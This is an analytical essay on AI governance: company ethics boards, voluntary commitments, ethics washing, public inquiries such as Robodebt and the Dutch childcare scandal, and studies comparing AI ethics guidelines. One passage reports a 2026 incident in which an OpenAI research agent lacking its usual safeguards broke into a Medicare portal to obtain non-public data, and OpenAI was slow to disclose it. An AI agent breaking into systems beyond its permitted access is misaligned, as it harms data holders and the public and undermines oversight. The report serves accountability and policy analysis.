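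In 2022 Axon's AI ethics board voted eight to four against a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers, the company's electric stun weapons. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools, a much broader plan than the one the board had rejected. Axon soon paused the project, but nine board members resigned.

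In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people, who were to meet four times that year. One withdrew within days. More than two thousand employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council about a week after announcing it, before it could give any advice.

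Axon's board failed because the company could ignore it on a question that mattered to the chief executive. Google's failed earlier, over whose values it should represent, and it's hard to see how a company could choose eight people whom both its employees and its political critics would accept. More power would have helped Axon's board but not Google's. Anthropic's trust has some of that power, since it can request an external review of a risk report and Anthropic needs its approval for the choice of reviewers.

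### Do companies follow their guidelines?

The philosopher Paul de Laat (2021) searched the web for evidence of what companies had done with their AI principles. His paper, *Companies Committed to Responsible AI*, covers 24 companies that build their own AI and had either published principles or joined the Partnership on AI, an industry-led coalition. He concluded that about three of the largest had taken valuable steps, above all by developing software tools, such as tools for detecting bias, and giving them away. About ten had publicly called for government regulation, mostly of high-risk uses.

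De Laat's findings are now mainly of historical interest, and they were always better evidence of companies' efforts than of results. De Laat relied on what companies had published in English and left out Chinese companies. A company can release an excellent tool for detecting bias without using it on its own products.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring scheme to compare the public record of 16 companies with eight commitments that companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

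A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence. The model may still be well protected against theft, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures private. The scores therefore measure disclosure at least as much as conduct. That is still a serious finding, because a promise that outsiders can't check is of little use to an assessor.

Companies sometimes report their own failures to follow their guidelines. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short. It finished one set of tests three days late and changed some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step, and one set was not designed to provide the required safety margin. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It began to track the missing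 techniques, but lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin.

Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, since outsiders would have struggled to discover most of it. It also shows how a company can restore compliance by changing the rule. The current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so reviewers could confirm that a risk report appeared on time without being able to confirm that it was correct.

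### Ethics washing

Critics suspect that companies make weak commitments deliberately. They accuse companies of ethics washing, which means using ethical language to improve their image or avert regulation without changing their conduct. De Laat attributes two versions of the charge to the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner and the legal scholar Elettra Bietti. Wagner argued that companies hope to weaken or delay regulation by presenting ethics as a new form of self-regulation. Bietti wrote of the "self-interested adoption of appearances of ethical behaviour", though she also warned against dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it.

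Some direct evidence supports Wagner's version. Taylor and Dencik cite the testimony of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's expert group on AI. The group had spent months working out "non-negotiable red lines" for the technology. According to Metzinger, its industry members then insisted that neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appear in the document. Taylor and Dencik also found that larger firms saw data ethics as a kind of insurance against public alarm. But they found that firms varied considerably, so the charge probably fits some much better than others. De Laat thought it did not apply to the three most active companies in his study.

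Wagner proposed conditions for serious ethics, including outside participation, independent oversight, transparent decisions, and a stable list of values that a company can justify. Google's 2018 list of forbidden applications was transparent but did not prove stable. Anthropic's policy does better on transparency and has made a start on oversight. However, it requires external review of a risk report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits important information from its public version.

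Defenders of voluntary rules reply that companies learn from them how to assess risk and that legislators can copy them. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes that frontier safety frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues that good practice spreads because companies compete for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He now wants legislation on risk assessment, outside testing and the pace of development. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that his company already follows, but the laws based on these frameworks are hard to explain if the frameworks' only purpose was to prevent legislation.

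Both sides can be right about different companies, or about the same company in different years. For an assessor, a company's motive matters less than whether others can check and compare its judgements. Anthropic largely concedes the critics' case on this point in its policy. It acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment, and recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are adequate.

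## What have public inquiries found, and what assessments have they proposed?

In a public inquiry, a parliament, government commission or public authority takes evidence and reports publicly. Some inquiries look ahead and advise on AI in general. Others investigate harm that has already happened, and can sometimes demand internal emails and legal advice that companies and government departments rarely publish.

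### Advice on AI in general: Villani and the House of Lords

In June 2017, the House of Lords appointed a committee to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 pieces of written evidence. That September, the French prime minister gave Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, six months to prepare a national AI strategy. The Lords could ask more openly how AI might affect the country than Villani, who had to deliver a plan to a government that already wanted one.

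Villani's report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (March 2018), was largely about keeping up with the United States and China. He proposed that France and Europe share more data and concentrate on health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. He also wanted AI to be explainable, ecological and inclusive, and he set a target for women to make up 40% of students on digital courses by 2020.

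The House of Lords thought Britain could lead on AI ethics, and its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (April 2018) suggested five principles for a national code. AI should serve the common good, be intelligible and fair, and leave people's privacy and data rights intact. Citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside AI, and nobody should give AI autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

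The two lists of values are fairly similar, but the proposed assessments differ. Villani suggested a discrimination impact assessment alongside the privacy assessment that European law already required. He also wanted a body of certified experts to audit algorithms, for instance by testing them on many invented user profiles. The Lords preferred a threshold. They thought it unacceptable to deploy a system that substantially affects someone's life unless it could fully and satisfactorily explain its decisions, even if this meant delaying the use of some neural networks.

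Suppose the hospital's triage tool is a neural network that ranks patients well, but its rankings can't be explained. Villani's auditors could test it on invented patients, half of whom need an interpreter, and pass it if equally ill patients were ranked equally. Under the Lords' rule, the tool would fail for lack of an explanation, however good its rankings were. Two advisers who each valued both fairness and explanation could therefore reach opposite verdicts on the tool. Mantelero worried about this kind of result, though here it comes more from the choice of test and threshold than from the choice of values.

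Neither government did much with these tests. President Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI within days of Villani's report, and France later set up four research institutes, a supercomputer and, in December 2019, a pilot committee on digital ethics. The Lords had advised against general AI-specific regulation and left the code to bodies the British government had already announced, such as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Their five principles never became a binding code. In December 2020, another Lords committee checking on progress was still asking the Centre to publish national standards for ethical AI.

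### Robodebt: an unlawful calculation

Robodebt was not AI in any usual sense. It was a simple automated calculation, a division followed by a comparison, which Australia's Department of Human Services used to recover welfare overpayments. Australian law set a person's benefit for each fortnight by their income in that fortnight, but the tax office's records covered longer periods. The department dealt with this mismatch by "income averaging":

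1. The system took a person's income for the year from the tax records and divided it by 26, the number of fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
3. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference, which might mean finding payslips from years earlier.
4. If the person didn't reply or couldn't prove their actual income, the department treated the average as real and demanded money back.

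Say someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The tax records show A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, the system concludes that the department overpaid this person by 0.5 × A$900 = A$450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, that makes a debt of A$5,850. The true debt is zero. (The figures are invented, but anyone with uneven earnings was exposed to this error.)

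Officials conceived the scheme in early 2015, just after the new social services minister, Scott Morrison, had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", according to an extract in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Government lawyers had already advised in late 2014 that averaging did not fit social security law. Tribunals later struck down debts based on averaging in numerous cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the scheme carried on. The terms of reference in barnoldlaw's *Robodebt* (2022) record that in November 2019 the Federal Court declared one such demand invalid, with the government's consent. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recounts that the government stopped raising debts solely from averages that month, and in 2020 reduced to zero all the debts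 that relied on averaging.

*Accountability and justice*, an earlier report that called for the Royal Commission, estimates that the government used Robodebt to raise A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. These figures omit much of the harm. The Commission heard from people whom the demands had driven to despair, and from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, delivered in July 2023, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

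A standard for machine learning systems would probably not have applied to Robodebt, because nothing in the scheme learned from data. A broader impact assessment would have needed to ask only whether the law allowed anyone to treat an average as a fortnightly income. Lawyers had answered that question before the scheme began, and officials went ahead anyway. Better scoring wouldn't have helped much unless somebody had been able to stop the scheme because of the answer.

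The Commission's proposals on automation address this problem of authority. It recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear way for people to seek review, plain-language explanations, and rules and algorithms that outside experts can examine. It also suggested a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. A brief by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) lists another recommendation that the welfare agency design its processes primarily around the people it serves.

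### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration used a learning algorithm to score the risk of childcare allowance applications, but the algorithm caused only part of the harm to parents. Working parents received the allowance in advance, based on estimates, and later had to show what they had paid. Staff examined applications with high risk scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the algorithm had used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as an indicator of risk, and that this was unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that, in 2018, the administration's systems still held records of the second nationality of 1.4 million Dutch citizens.

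What happened after selection was worse. Fraud investigators treated all the clients of some childcare agencies as suspects and stopped their allowances before checking each case. If a parent lacked a document or had failed to pay a small part of the fees, officials demanded the whole year's allowance back, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents they labelled grossly negligent could not get an ordinary repayment plan. The highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

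A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax administration. The government resigned the next month. Estimates at the time put the number of wronged parents at about 26,000, and the government promised each of them at least €30,000.

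An assessor who examined only the risk model could have found the nationality indicator and had it removed. The model would then have selected a different group of parents, and officials would still have ruined them for the same small mistakes. The likelihood of harm depended partly on the model, but its severity depended mostly on the repayment rule. The hospital has a similar reason to look beyond its software, because a low ranking does more damage if nobody checks it again.

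### Three investigations in 2026

The UK Parliament has now moved somewhat away from the Lords' caution. Its Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, asked whether existing law was enough to protect human rights from AI. It took more than 70 written submissions, held ten evidence sessions and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The committee heard about software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and about tools that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that the law was patchy and let powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

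The committee wants a dedicated AI Bill that sorts systems by risk, with light duties for uses such as planning social events. Systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them, and every organisation in the supply chain would have to look for and prevent unacceptable risks. The committee would ban some uses, including emotional inference, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026). It would also ban very powerful AI that risks "widespread and very serious harm", for instance because it can evade human control. Although the inquiry was about rights, it covers some of the same risks as companies' frontier safety frameworks. It does not, however, quantify the harm, as OpenAI does with its figure of thousands of deaths.

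Prior approval would be a big change for the triage tool, because British regulators currently lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them, as the committee notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee also holds that a person's mere presence in the process is not meaningful human involvement, so the vendor couldn't satisfy the committee by having a nurse click "accept" on every ranking. But the committee leaves much of the detail to codes of practice and doesn't provide a formula for deciding when longer waits for some patients make a tool high-risk.

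The Australian investigation stemmed from a breach on 19 June 2026 by an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards. After failing to get non-public data from a health institute, the agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs, but waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible. It wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found the message the next day. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patients'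 records.

Under its *Terms of Reference*, a rapid review led by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had to determine whether the country's laws, governance and information sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure were inadequate, and that the government's procedures suited malicious attacks better than an AI system that nobody had told to attack. It recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines, including incidents of misaligned behaviour outside cybersecurity.

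In November the Australian government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out independent assessments of models, and companies that refused them could face penalties. The reviewers also suggested making it a crime to develop a model that engages in harmful conduct without taking reasonable steps to prevent that harm. An assessor would have to decide which steps were reasonable.

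In the United States, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) investigated companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The committees obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on infrastructure in the United States, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day.

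The chairs found that such models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that much of their use is hard to trace. They fear a repeat of what happened with Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei's products in 2012, but carriers kept buying them, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and another Chinese firm. The chairs also argue that Chinese developers copied capabilities from American models, and that anyone can strip the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model for a few thousand dollars.

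The chairs' 12 recommendations include systematic evaluation of Chinese models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product, according to Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs would also bar these models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They believe ordinary evaluations may miss some of the models' flaws, which helps explain why they want these bans as well as tests. A Chinese model could therefore pass every test and still be unacceptable to them.

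### How terms of reference shape what counts as harm

An inquiry's terms of reference, which set out what it must examine, largely determine which harms its members look for and influence the assessments they propose.

| Inquiry | Task | Main harms considered | Assessment or check proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villani, France (2018) | Prepare a national AI strategy | Lost competitiveness, then discrimination and exclusion | Discrimination impact assessment and expert audits |
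| House of Lords, UK (2018) | Consider economic, ethical and social implications | Unfair or unintelligible decisions, missed economic opportunities | Full explanation before deployment, if the impact on people is substantial |
| Dutch parliamentary committee (2020) | Find out how the pursuit of childcare benefit fraud went wrong and what ministers knew | Breaches of the rule of law | No scoring method, though parliament later called for human rights assessments of algorithms that evaluate people |
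| Robodebt Royal Commission, Australia (2023) | Trace the scheme's origins, the handling of concerns and the effects | Illegality and its human cost | Open rules, a route to review, and an auditing body |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights, UK (2026) | Decide whether existing law protects human rights | Discrimination, loss of privacy, lack of remedies | Risk tiers, prior approval and due diligence |
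| PM&C rapid review, Australia (2026) | Check the government's readiness for AI-driven cyber incidents | Security breaches and late disclosure | Compulsory incident reporting, with independent model assessments in the government's plans |
| House committee chairs, US (2026) | Examine the adoption of Chinese open-weight models | Threats to national security, dependence on China, lost markets | Systematic evaluation of Chinese models and a record of AI components |

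Suppose the triage vendor builds its tool on Qwen and runs it on the hospital's own servers, so patients' records never leave the building. That counts in its favour on a privacy benchmark. An American hospital might still have to reject the tool under the House chairs' proposals, because emergency care could well count as a sensitive function in critical infrastructure. Switching to an American model on a remote server would remove the national security objection but might increase the privacy risk. Neither the privacy benchmark nor the national security benchmark would measure the unequal waits.

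Much of this variety comes from the different questions that governments and parliaments asked. The Joint Committee on Human Rights could accept every fact in the House chairs' report, and the chairs could agree that software should not discriminate against prisoners. A hospital can also use several benchmarks at once, though it then has to decide what to do when they conflict. The two British inquiries are useful to compare because they come from the same parliament. The Lords opposed general AI legislation in 2018, and the joint committee demanded it in 2026. The joint committee's narrower focus on rights probably contributed to that change, as did eight years of experience with the technology.

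Inquiries can recommend more than their terms of reference require. Villani had to write an economic strategy and still proposed a test for discrimination, and the Australian reviewers went beyond cybersecurity when they recommended reports on misaligned behaviour. However, the Australian terms did not ask the reviewers to establish why OpenAI had let an agent without the usual safeguards onto the internet. An assessor would need to know that to estimate the likelihood of another such incident.

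### Do inquiries have better evidence?

The best reason for an assessor to read public inquiries is that some of them establish what officials knew about a problem, and when. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme held 46 days of hearings with more than 100 witnesses and could compel people to testify and hand over documents, so it could trace what officials knew about the scheme's legal problem. No citizens' group could have done this, and a department has little incentive to publish such a history of itself. The Commission was expensive, with a budget of A$30 million according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, Australia's financial regulator.

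Forward-looking inquiries have less of an advantage. Villani and the British committees relied mainly on people who were willing to talk to them, as a bottom-up initiative might. Even a parliament can struggle to use its formal powers on a foreign company. AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026) reports that an Australian Senate inquiry called the two companies' chief executives after the Medicare breach. Neither company would attend the hearing on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026). Days later, representatives of both appeared before a different parliamentary committee, where OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*).

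The Medicare documents show the same imbalance. A senator requested almost 100 pages of messages and a minister tabled them, so the public can follow the government's response almost hour by hour. But what is known about the agent's actions on 19 June comes mostly from OpenAI, which discovered the breach and chose when to report it. PM&C acknowledges that developers are best placed to observe their models' behaviour and that Australia will depend on their cooperation. Compulsory reporting would reduce that dependence, but a government can't easily enforce a duty to report an incident it doesn't know about.

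The House chairs also had access to classified briefings, and their report has a classified annex, so readers can't check that part of the evidence. The public part shows that American companies use Chinese models and why. It gives weaker evidence that this use has harmed the companies' customers, and the chairs call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive".

Documented cases still help in scoring severity. Community Legal Centres Australia describes Robodebt recipients who could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress, and protective flags that lapsed from vulnerable people's files. These cases contradict a common assumption among designers of automated systems that anyone who receives a wrong decision will contest it. A hospital that expects patients to complain if the tool ranks them too low should consider that some may be unable to, especially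 those who would need an interpreter.

The cases are much less useful for scoring likelihood, because parliaments and royal commissions tend to investigate failures. To estimate how often automated decisions go wrong, an assessor would also need to know how many similar systems caused no serious harm. Inquiries can't supply that number, though a public register of systems and incidents might.

Assessors could also test their methods on these cases. They could give several teams the information officials had about Robodebt in early 2015, including the lawyers' advice, and ask them to rate the scheme's risk without telling them what happened next. Robodebt is so well known in Australia that the teams should probably come from elsewhere, and the organisers would have to change some details. A method that rated the scheme as low risk would need to be improved.

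## How far do the documents agree on values?

Mantelero blamed the lack of a common standard partly on a variety of values, but he had not measured that variety. Other researchers have since compared hundreds of documents. Most of these documents list the same few values, above all transparency, fairness, privacy and some form of accountability. They agree much less on what these words mean and how to act on them. Part of the agreement on words comes from how researchers count.

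### From 84 documents to 436

The best-known comparison is *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They collected 84 documents, including Google's 2018 principles, the Montréal and Toronto declarations and the reports by Villani and the House of Lords, and grouped the values in them under 11 principles. Transparency appears in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. These five each appear in more than half of the documents, but none of the 11 appears in all of them. Dignity appears in only 13 documents and solidarity in six.

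In *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), Hagendorff compared only guidelines that had mattered in the international debate, 21 in the preprint and 22 in the published version. He left out most company policies and most documents about a single country. He counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it in at least a paragraph, with an exception for very short texts. By that measure, privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 of the preprint's 21 guidelines. Hagendorff noticed that engineers already had technical ways to address the most popular values, such as software that detects bias.

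Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 documents. Fjeld had noticed that some vocabulary recurred in new sets of principles and wanted to know how similar it really was (*Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles*, Berkman Klein Center, 2020). Her team found eight themes. Fairness was in every document, and privacy and accountability were each in 97%, according to the summary of earlier work in *Worldwide AI ethics*, by Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023).

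Unlike these teams, Rudschies, Schneider and Simon (2021) concentrated on who disagreed with whom. For *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate*, they read 40 guidelines twice each, found 49 principles, and compared public bodies, expert groups and companies.

| Share of guidelines that mention | Public bodies (14) | Expert groups (14) | Companies (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 86% | 93% | 83% |
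| Non-discrimination and fairness | 93% | 79% | 75% |
| Accountability | 79% | 86% | 58% |
| Explainability | 93% | 86% | 50% |
| Democracy and the rule of law | 71% | 43% | 8% |
| Freedom | 71% | 64% | 0% |
| Dignity | 43% | 50% | 0% |

Companies tended to mention values that the law already protects or that engineers know how to build in. The zeros make the differences look larger than they are, because five of the 12 companies endorsed human rights in general, which include freedom, and with so few companies one document changes a figure by eight percentage points. But the gaps on explainability and democracy are large enough to take seriously.

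Corrêa and colleagues later analysed 200 documents, more than twice Jobin's sample, from 37 countries and in five languages, and identified 17 principles. According to Nanowerk's *Researchers measure global consensus over the ethical use of AI*, privacy, transparency and accountability were again prominent, while truthfulness, intellectual property and children's rights got little attention. Most of the documents contained neither practical methods nor calls for binding rules.

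*Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024) analysed the full text of 436 documents. Software cut the texts into 40-word segments and grouped segments in which the same words occurred together. This produced three broad vocabularies: a technical one about models and their applications, a regulatory one about laws and policies, and one about business and innovation. Technical passages used descriptive words like "often", while regulatory passages used prescriptive words like "must". Terms about transparency and trust had spread so widely that they no longer distinguished one group of texts from another. An engineer and a regulator may therefore both write about transparency but be discussing rather different things.

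The newest comparison, Faveri and Bhasin's *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), records which goals, methods and principles appear in 74 national AI strategies. Ethical use of AI is a principle in 68 of them, but human rights are a goal in only 23, and fewer than 30 encourage public consultation. Faveri and Bhasin call this pattern "divergence-within-convergence". A government can protect human rights without making them a goal of its AI strategy, so the figure of 23 doesn't measure how many governments care about them.

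### How coding can create agreement

All of these numbers depend on coding, which means labelling passages with categories that a researcher can count. Suppose the vendor of the triage tool writes "we take responsibility for our products", and a hospital writes that patients may challenge a ranking before an independent ombudsman. A typical study would treat them like this:

1. The researchers decide whether the two documents belong in their sample.
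2. They label the relevant passages, perhaps "responsibility" for the vendor's and "accountability" for the hospital's.
3. They group similar labels into principles. Jobin and colleagues put responsibility, accountability, liability and acting with integrity into one group.
4. They count the documents in which each principle appears.

The vendor and the hospital now agree on responsibility, but the vendor has only promised to behave well, while the hospital has let someone else judge whether it does. An assessor would look for the hospital's ombudsman but would hardly know what to look for at the vendor. Gornet and colleagues also merged the two ideas when they compared earlier studies, acknowledging that the meanings differ but explaining that "we are trying to group together rather than separate".

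Rudschies and colleagues counted responsibility and accountability separately. Eight of the 12 companies in their sample mentioned responsibility and seven mentioned accountability. A merged principle would have covered between eight and 12 companies, even though five never mentioned accountability.

Splitting principles can exaggerate disagreement. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the OECD's revised principles of 2024 put fairness and privacy inside a single principle about the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. One coder could reasonably count that as one principle and another as five.

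Another problem with counting how many documents mention an issue is that short and long documents count equally. In Hagendorff's table, Microsoft's 75-word entry and the longest IEEE document, at 108,092 words, each get one tick per issue. Coders also miss mentions. Hagendorff reported that none of the guidelines he reviewed discussed existential threats, although his sample included the Asilomar principles, one of which is about catastrophic and existential risks.

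Computer searches don't remove the problem, because the measured level of agreement on fairness still depends partly on the search rule. When Gornet and colleagues filtered their corpus with Jobin's keywords, only 78 of the 436 documents (18%) fell under justice and fairness, yet "fair" or "fairness" appears in 72% of the same documents. The filter was presumably much stricter than a search for one word. Jobin and colleagues, reading by hand, had found the principle in 81% of their own documents.

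Measured agreement also depends on who wrote the documents. In the study by Rudschies and colleagues, 19 of 40 guidelines mention freedom, which is just under half. Without the company guidelines, it would be 19 of 28, or 68%. Whether most guidelines mention freedom therefore depends on how many companies the researchers included. Rudschies and colleagues object to any majority test, because a value can be important even if powerful authors leave it out.

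### Are these independent samples?

Several studies with similar results would be good evidence of agreement if each had looked at different documents. Gornet and colleagues checked how much the studies' samples overlap. Their comparison includes *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, in which Tidjon and Khomh (2022) counted keywords in documents from 29 countries. In the comparison table, the diagonal gives the size of each sample, and the other cells show how many documents two samples share.

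| | Jobin and colleagues | Fjeld and colleagues | Hagendorff | Tidjon and Khomh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 83 | 20 | 18 | 3 |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 20 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Hagendorff | 18 | 12 | 21 | 3 |
| Tidjon and Khomh | 3 | 2 | 3 | 29 |

(Gornet's team counted the samples slightly differently from some of the original researchers, and found far fewer documents for Tidjon and Khomh than the 100 documents and websites they report.)

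Jobin's and Fjeld's samples together contain 100 different documents, only 20 of which are in both, so the two teams may disagree about which principle is most common because they read different documents. Of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines, 18 are also in Jobin's sample, so his results mostly show how another reader interprets the same texts. The most useful comparison is probably between Jobin's sample and Tidjon and Khomh's, because they share only three documents and transparency is the most common principle in both.

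Reviews that combine earlier reviews can count the same document more than once. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) combines earlier reviews, including ones of 70, 47 and 200 guidelines, to see where the principles converge. By Gornet's count, the review of 47 guidelines shares 31 documents with Fjeld's sample of 37, so combining those two would count 31 texts twice. This method gives more weight to well-known documents, which may appear in several reviews, than to obscure ones, which may appear in none.

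Even a single sample can contain several documents from the same organisation. Hagendorff's 21 guidelines include three annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and two versions of *Ethically Aligned Design*, so two organisations account for five of the 21.

### Whose documents are they?

Most of the documents come from rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom produced more than a third of Jobin's sample, and no individual African or South American country is represented. In Tidjon and Khomh's study, US documents contained 167 of the 521 mentions of principles.

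Language narrows the samples further. Rudschies and colleagues used only documents in English, as did Gornet and colleagues. Gornet's team also excluded unofficial translations because they can bring in the translator's moral assumptions, giving the example of a Chinese term usually translated as "harmony". This is sensible if the aim is to compare words, but it also removes some of the documents most likely to contain different ideas.

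Corrêa and colleagues argued that anyone looking for a global consensus should not select documents by popularity, as they thought Jobin and Hagendorff had done. In Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, Nicholas Kluge Corrêa says the team sought out perspectives from Asia, Latin America and Africa. Most of its 200 documents still came from Western Europe, North America and Asia. Faveri and Bhasin included more African material, such as strategies from Kenya, Nigeria and Zambia, but they too left out strategies that weren't in English.

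This probably hides less disagreement about vocabulary than critics fear, since privacy, transparency and accountability were also prominent in the broader sample. However, some of that similarity may be due to Western influence. *AI ethics with Chinese characteristics*, a survey of Chinese academic literature, identifies 110 papers that referred to guidelines. Of these, 43 mentioned the EU's data protection regulation, 40 its ethics guidelines, 37 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and 28 guidelines from the Chinese government. Scholars who adopt a European principle may sincerely believe in it, but their agreement is weak evidence that different cultures arrived at the same values separately.

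### Privacy in three documents

Jobin and colleagues found that documents using the same words disagreed about what a principle means, why it matters, whom or what it applies to, and how to put it into practice. Three documents from outside Europe and North America show how much people can disagree even when they all endorse privacy.

According to Corrêa and colleagues, China's 2018 white paper on AI standards accepts that AI may obtain more information about people than they have consented to give, and doesn't necessarily treat this as a violation of their privacy. A discussion paper for India's national strategy treats consent as essential, and argues that people must become much more aware of how organisations use data for their consent to be effective. Research ICT Africa, a South African research institute, recommended in 2019 that countries protect both individual and collective privacy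 when data crosses borders.

Three assessors could tick "privacy" on the same form and mean different things by it. Suppose the triage tool infers from a patient's answers that she is pregnant, which she has not told anyone, and the vendor stores the records abroad. An assessor following the Chinese reading might see no breach in the inference itself. One following the Indian paper would ask whether the patient understood what she was agreeing to, and might want a public information campaign. One following the South African recommendation would also ask what the records reveal about her community, even if every patient in it had consented.

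The reasons for holding a value also differ. Jobin and colleagues found that some authors treat privacy as a right, while a few value it because it supports freedom or trust. An assessor who values privacy only because it supports trust might give a low severity score to a leak that nobody will ever discover, but one who considers privacy a right could not justify a low score on the same grounds.

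Putting one principle into practice can also conflict with another. Jobin and colleagues give the example of developers who want larger and more diverse datasets to reduce bias, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. The triage vendor would face this conflict because it can't easily make the tool work better for patients who need an interpreter without collecting more of their records. The documents seldom say which principle should take priority. They also don't settle what fairness requires, and some mathematical measures of fairness are incompatible.

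### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

The AI principles resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which doctors have used for decades: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. Some researchers had found this resemblance reassuring. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), by Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute, argues that it is misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

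- **Common aims.** Doctors and patients broadly want the same thing, and doctors have a duty to put the patient's interests first. The employees of an AI company have their main duty to shareholders, and nobody in AI development has the position of a patient.
- **A professional history.** Medicine has revised its norms after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, for example. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems harm.
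- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, licensing boards and past cases help doctors turn a principle into a decision. Methods for building values into software exist, but researchers have tried them mostly in universities, where commercial pressure is weaker.
- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise. Most programmers don't need a licence in the first place.

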